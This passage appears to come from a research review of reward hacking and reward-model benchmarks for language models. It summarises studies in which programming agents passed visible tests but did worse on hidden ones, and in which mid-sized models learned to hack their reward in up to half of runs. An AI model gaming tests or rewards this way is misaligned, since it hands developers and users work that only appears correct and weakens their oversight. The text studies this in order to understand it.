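Later results on language models are mixed. *SpecBench* (2026) gave programming agents visible tests and then ran hidden ones. Weak and strong models both passed nearly all the visible tests, but the stronger models did better on the hidden tests, so the gap between their visible and hidden scores was smaller, though even the strongest had one. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a threshold-like relation between model size and hacking in its own environment, which is more like the sudden drops in earlier results. In that environment, base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families ended training with hack rates of 45% to 50%.

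These findings are compatible. A more capable model is better at both finding loopholes and doing the task properly, and which effect dominates probably depends on which is easier.

### Benchmarks for language-model reward models

Developers who train language models on human preferences first train a reward model, which scores each answer. They usually judge the reward model by its accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it scores the preferred answer highest. In RewardBench 2, a benchmark that Malik and colleagues released in 2025, the reward model must pick the best of four answers, according to *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026). Random scoring would therefore be right 25% of the time.

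Better reward models tend to delay the harm from over-optimisation. Karwowski and colleagues cite Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), who found that true reward fell less with larger reward models and those trained on more data. But a reward model's high benchmark score is a much less reliable sign of how good the trained language model will be.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models. They used another reward model as a stand-in for the true reward and measured how much the stand-in reward rose. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and this gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

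*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models reflect individual users' preferences, reports a rank correlation of 0.37 between its scores and the results of reinforcement learning. Two other personalised benchmarks had correlations of 0.03 and 0.14. The exact values suggest that the paper compared only six reward models, which is too few to distinguish any of these correlations from chance.

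Benchmark scores may be more useful for predicting how well a reward model chooses among finished answers. In counselling dialogues, *PRMB* (2026) found a correlation of 0.63 between reward models' RewardBench 2 rankings and the quality of the answers they selected, and 0.70 for its own benchmark. It measured quality by similarity to a reference counsellor's reply. Its p-values imply that it tested about nine reward models, too few for the difference between the two correlations to mean much.

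Some reward models write out reasons before they judge, and they can pick the right answer for a bad reason. *R-Align* (2026) found that accuracy on the final judgement predicted training results only weakly. A score that also took the reasons into account correlated with those results at 0.947 on one benchmark. This is promising, but the evidence comes from the team that proposed the score.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach poorly

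A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of the scores it gives to answers, while learning also depends on the gaps between those scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow if the reward model gives similar scores to the answers that the language model is likely to write. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to one over the cube root of the variance of those scores.

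Suppose a language model's answers are good about half the time, mediocre about half the time, and almost never terrible.

| Answer | Scores from reward model 1 | Scores from reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 1 |
| Mediocre | 0.98 | −1 |
| Terrible | −1 | −0.5 |

The first reward model ranks all three pairs correctly. The second wrongly ranks the terrible answer above the mediocre one, so its accuracy is only two thirds. But the difference in reward between the two answers the language model actually writes is 0.02 under the first and 2 under the second. With simple policy-gradient training, which raises the probability of answers that score above average, the language model initially learns 100 times as fast from the second reward model.

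For a weaker language model that writes good and terrible answers equally often, the first reward model works better for training, with a gap of 2 instead of 1.5. So no single ranking of reward models can be right for every language model. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that training on a proxy with a higher variance could even work better than training on the true reward.

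Shang and colleagues show another reason why some errors help. In their simplest case, where answers share no features, policy-gradient training strengthens an answer at a rate equal to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one has 0.8 and 10%, and all others have −1. The average reward is then about −0.82. Training strengthens the mediocre answer at a rate of 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.162 and the best one at 0.001 × 1.82 = 0.0018, about 89 times as slowly. It soon concentrates on the mediocre answer and can stall there for a very long time. If a faulty reward gives the mediocre answer −1, training strengthens only the best answer.

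The reward distances don't measure how a reward affects learning speed. Badly chosen potential shaping, for example, may slow learning even though it doesn't change how the reward ranks policies, and an error that does change the ranking may speed learning up.

Shang and colleagues tried a version of accuracy that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if all the worse answers still score below the language model's current average, because training rarely makes such answers more likely. This version usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them also stayed below 0.4.

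They also tested partial credit, a simple kind of intermediate reward. A language model had to follow two instructions at once, such as starting its reply with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction it followed, and the other gave 1 only for following both. When one instruction was much easier than the other, the model sometimes learned only the easy one with partial credit but learned both with the stricter reward. In other cases with an equally large difference in difficulty, the model learned both quickly with partial credit, and the stricter reward failed.
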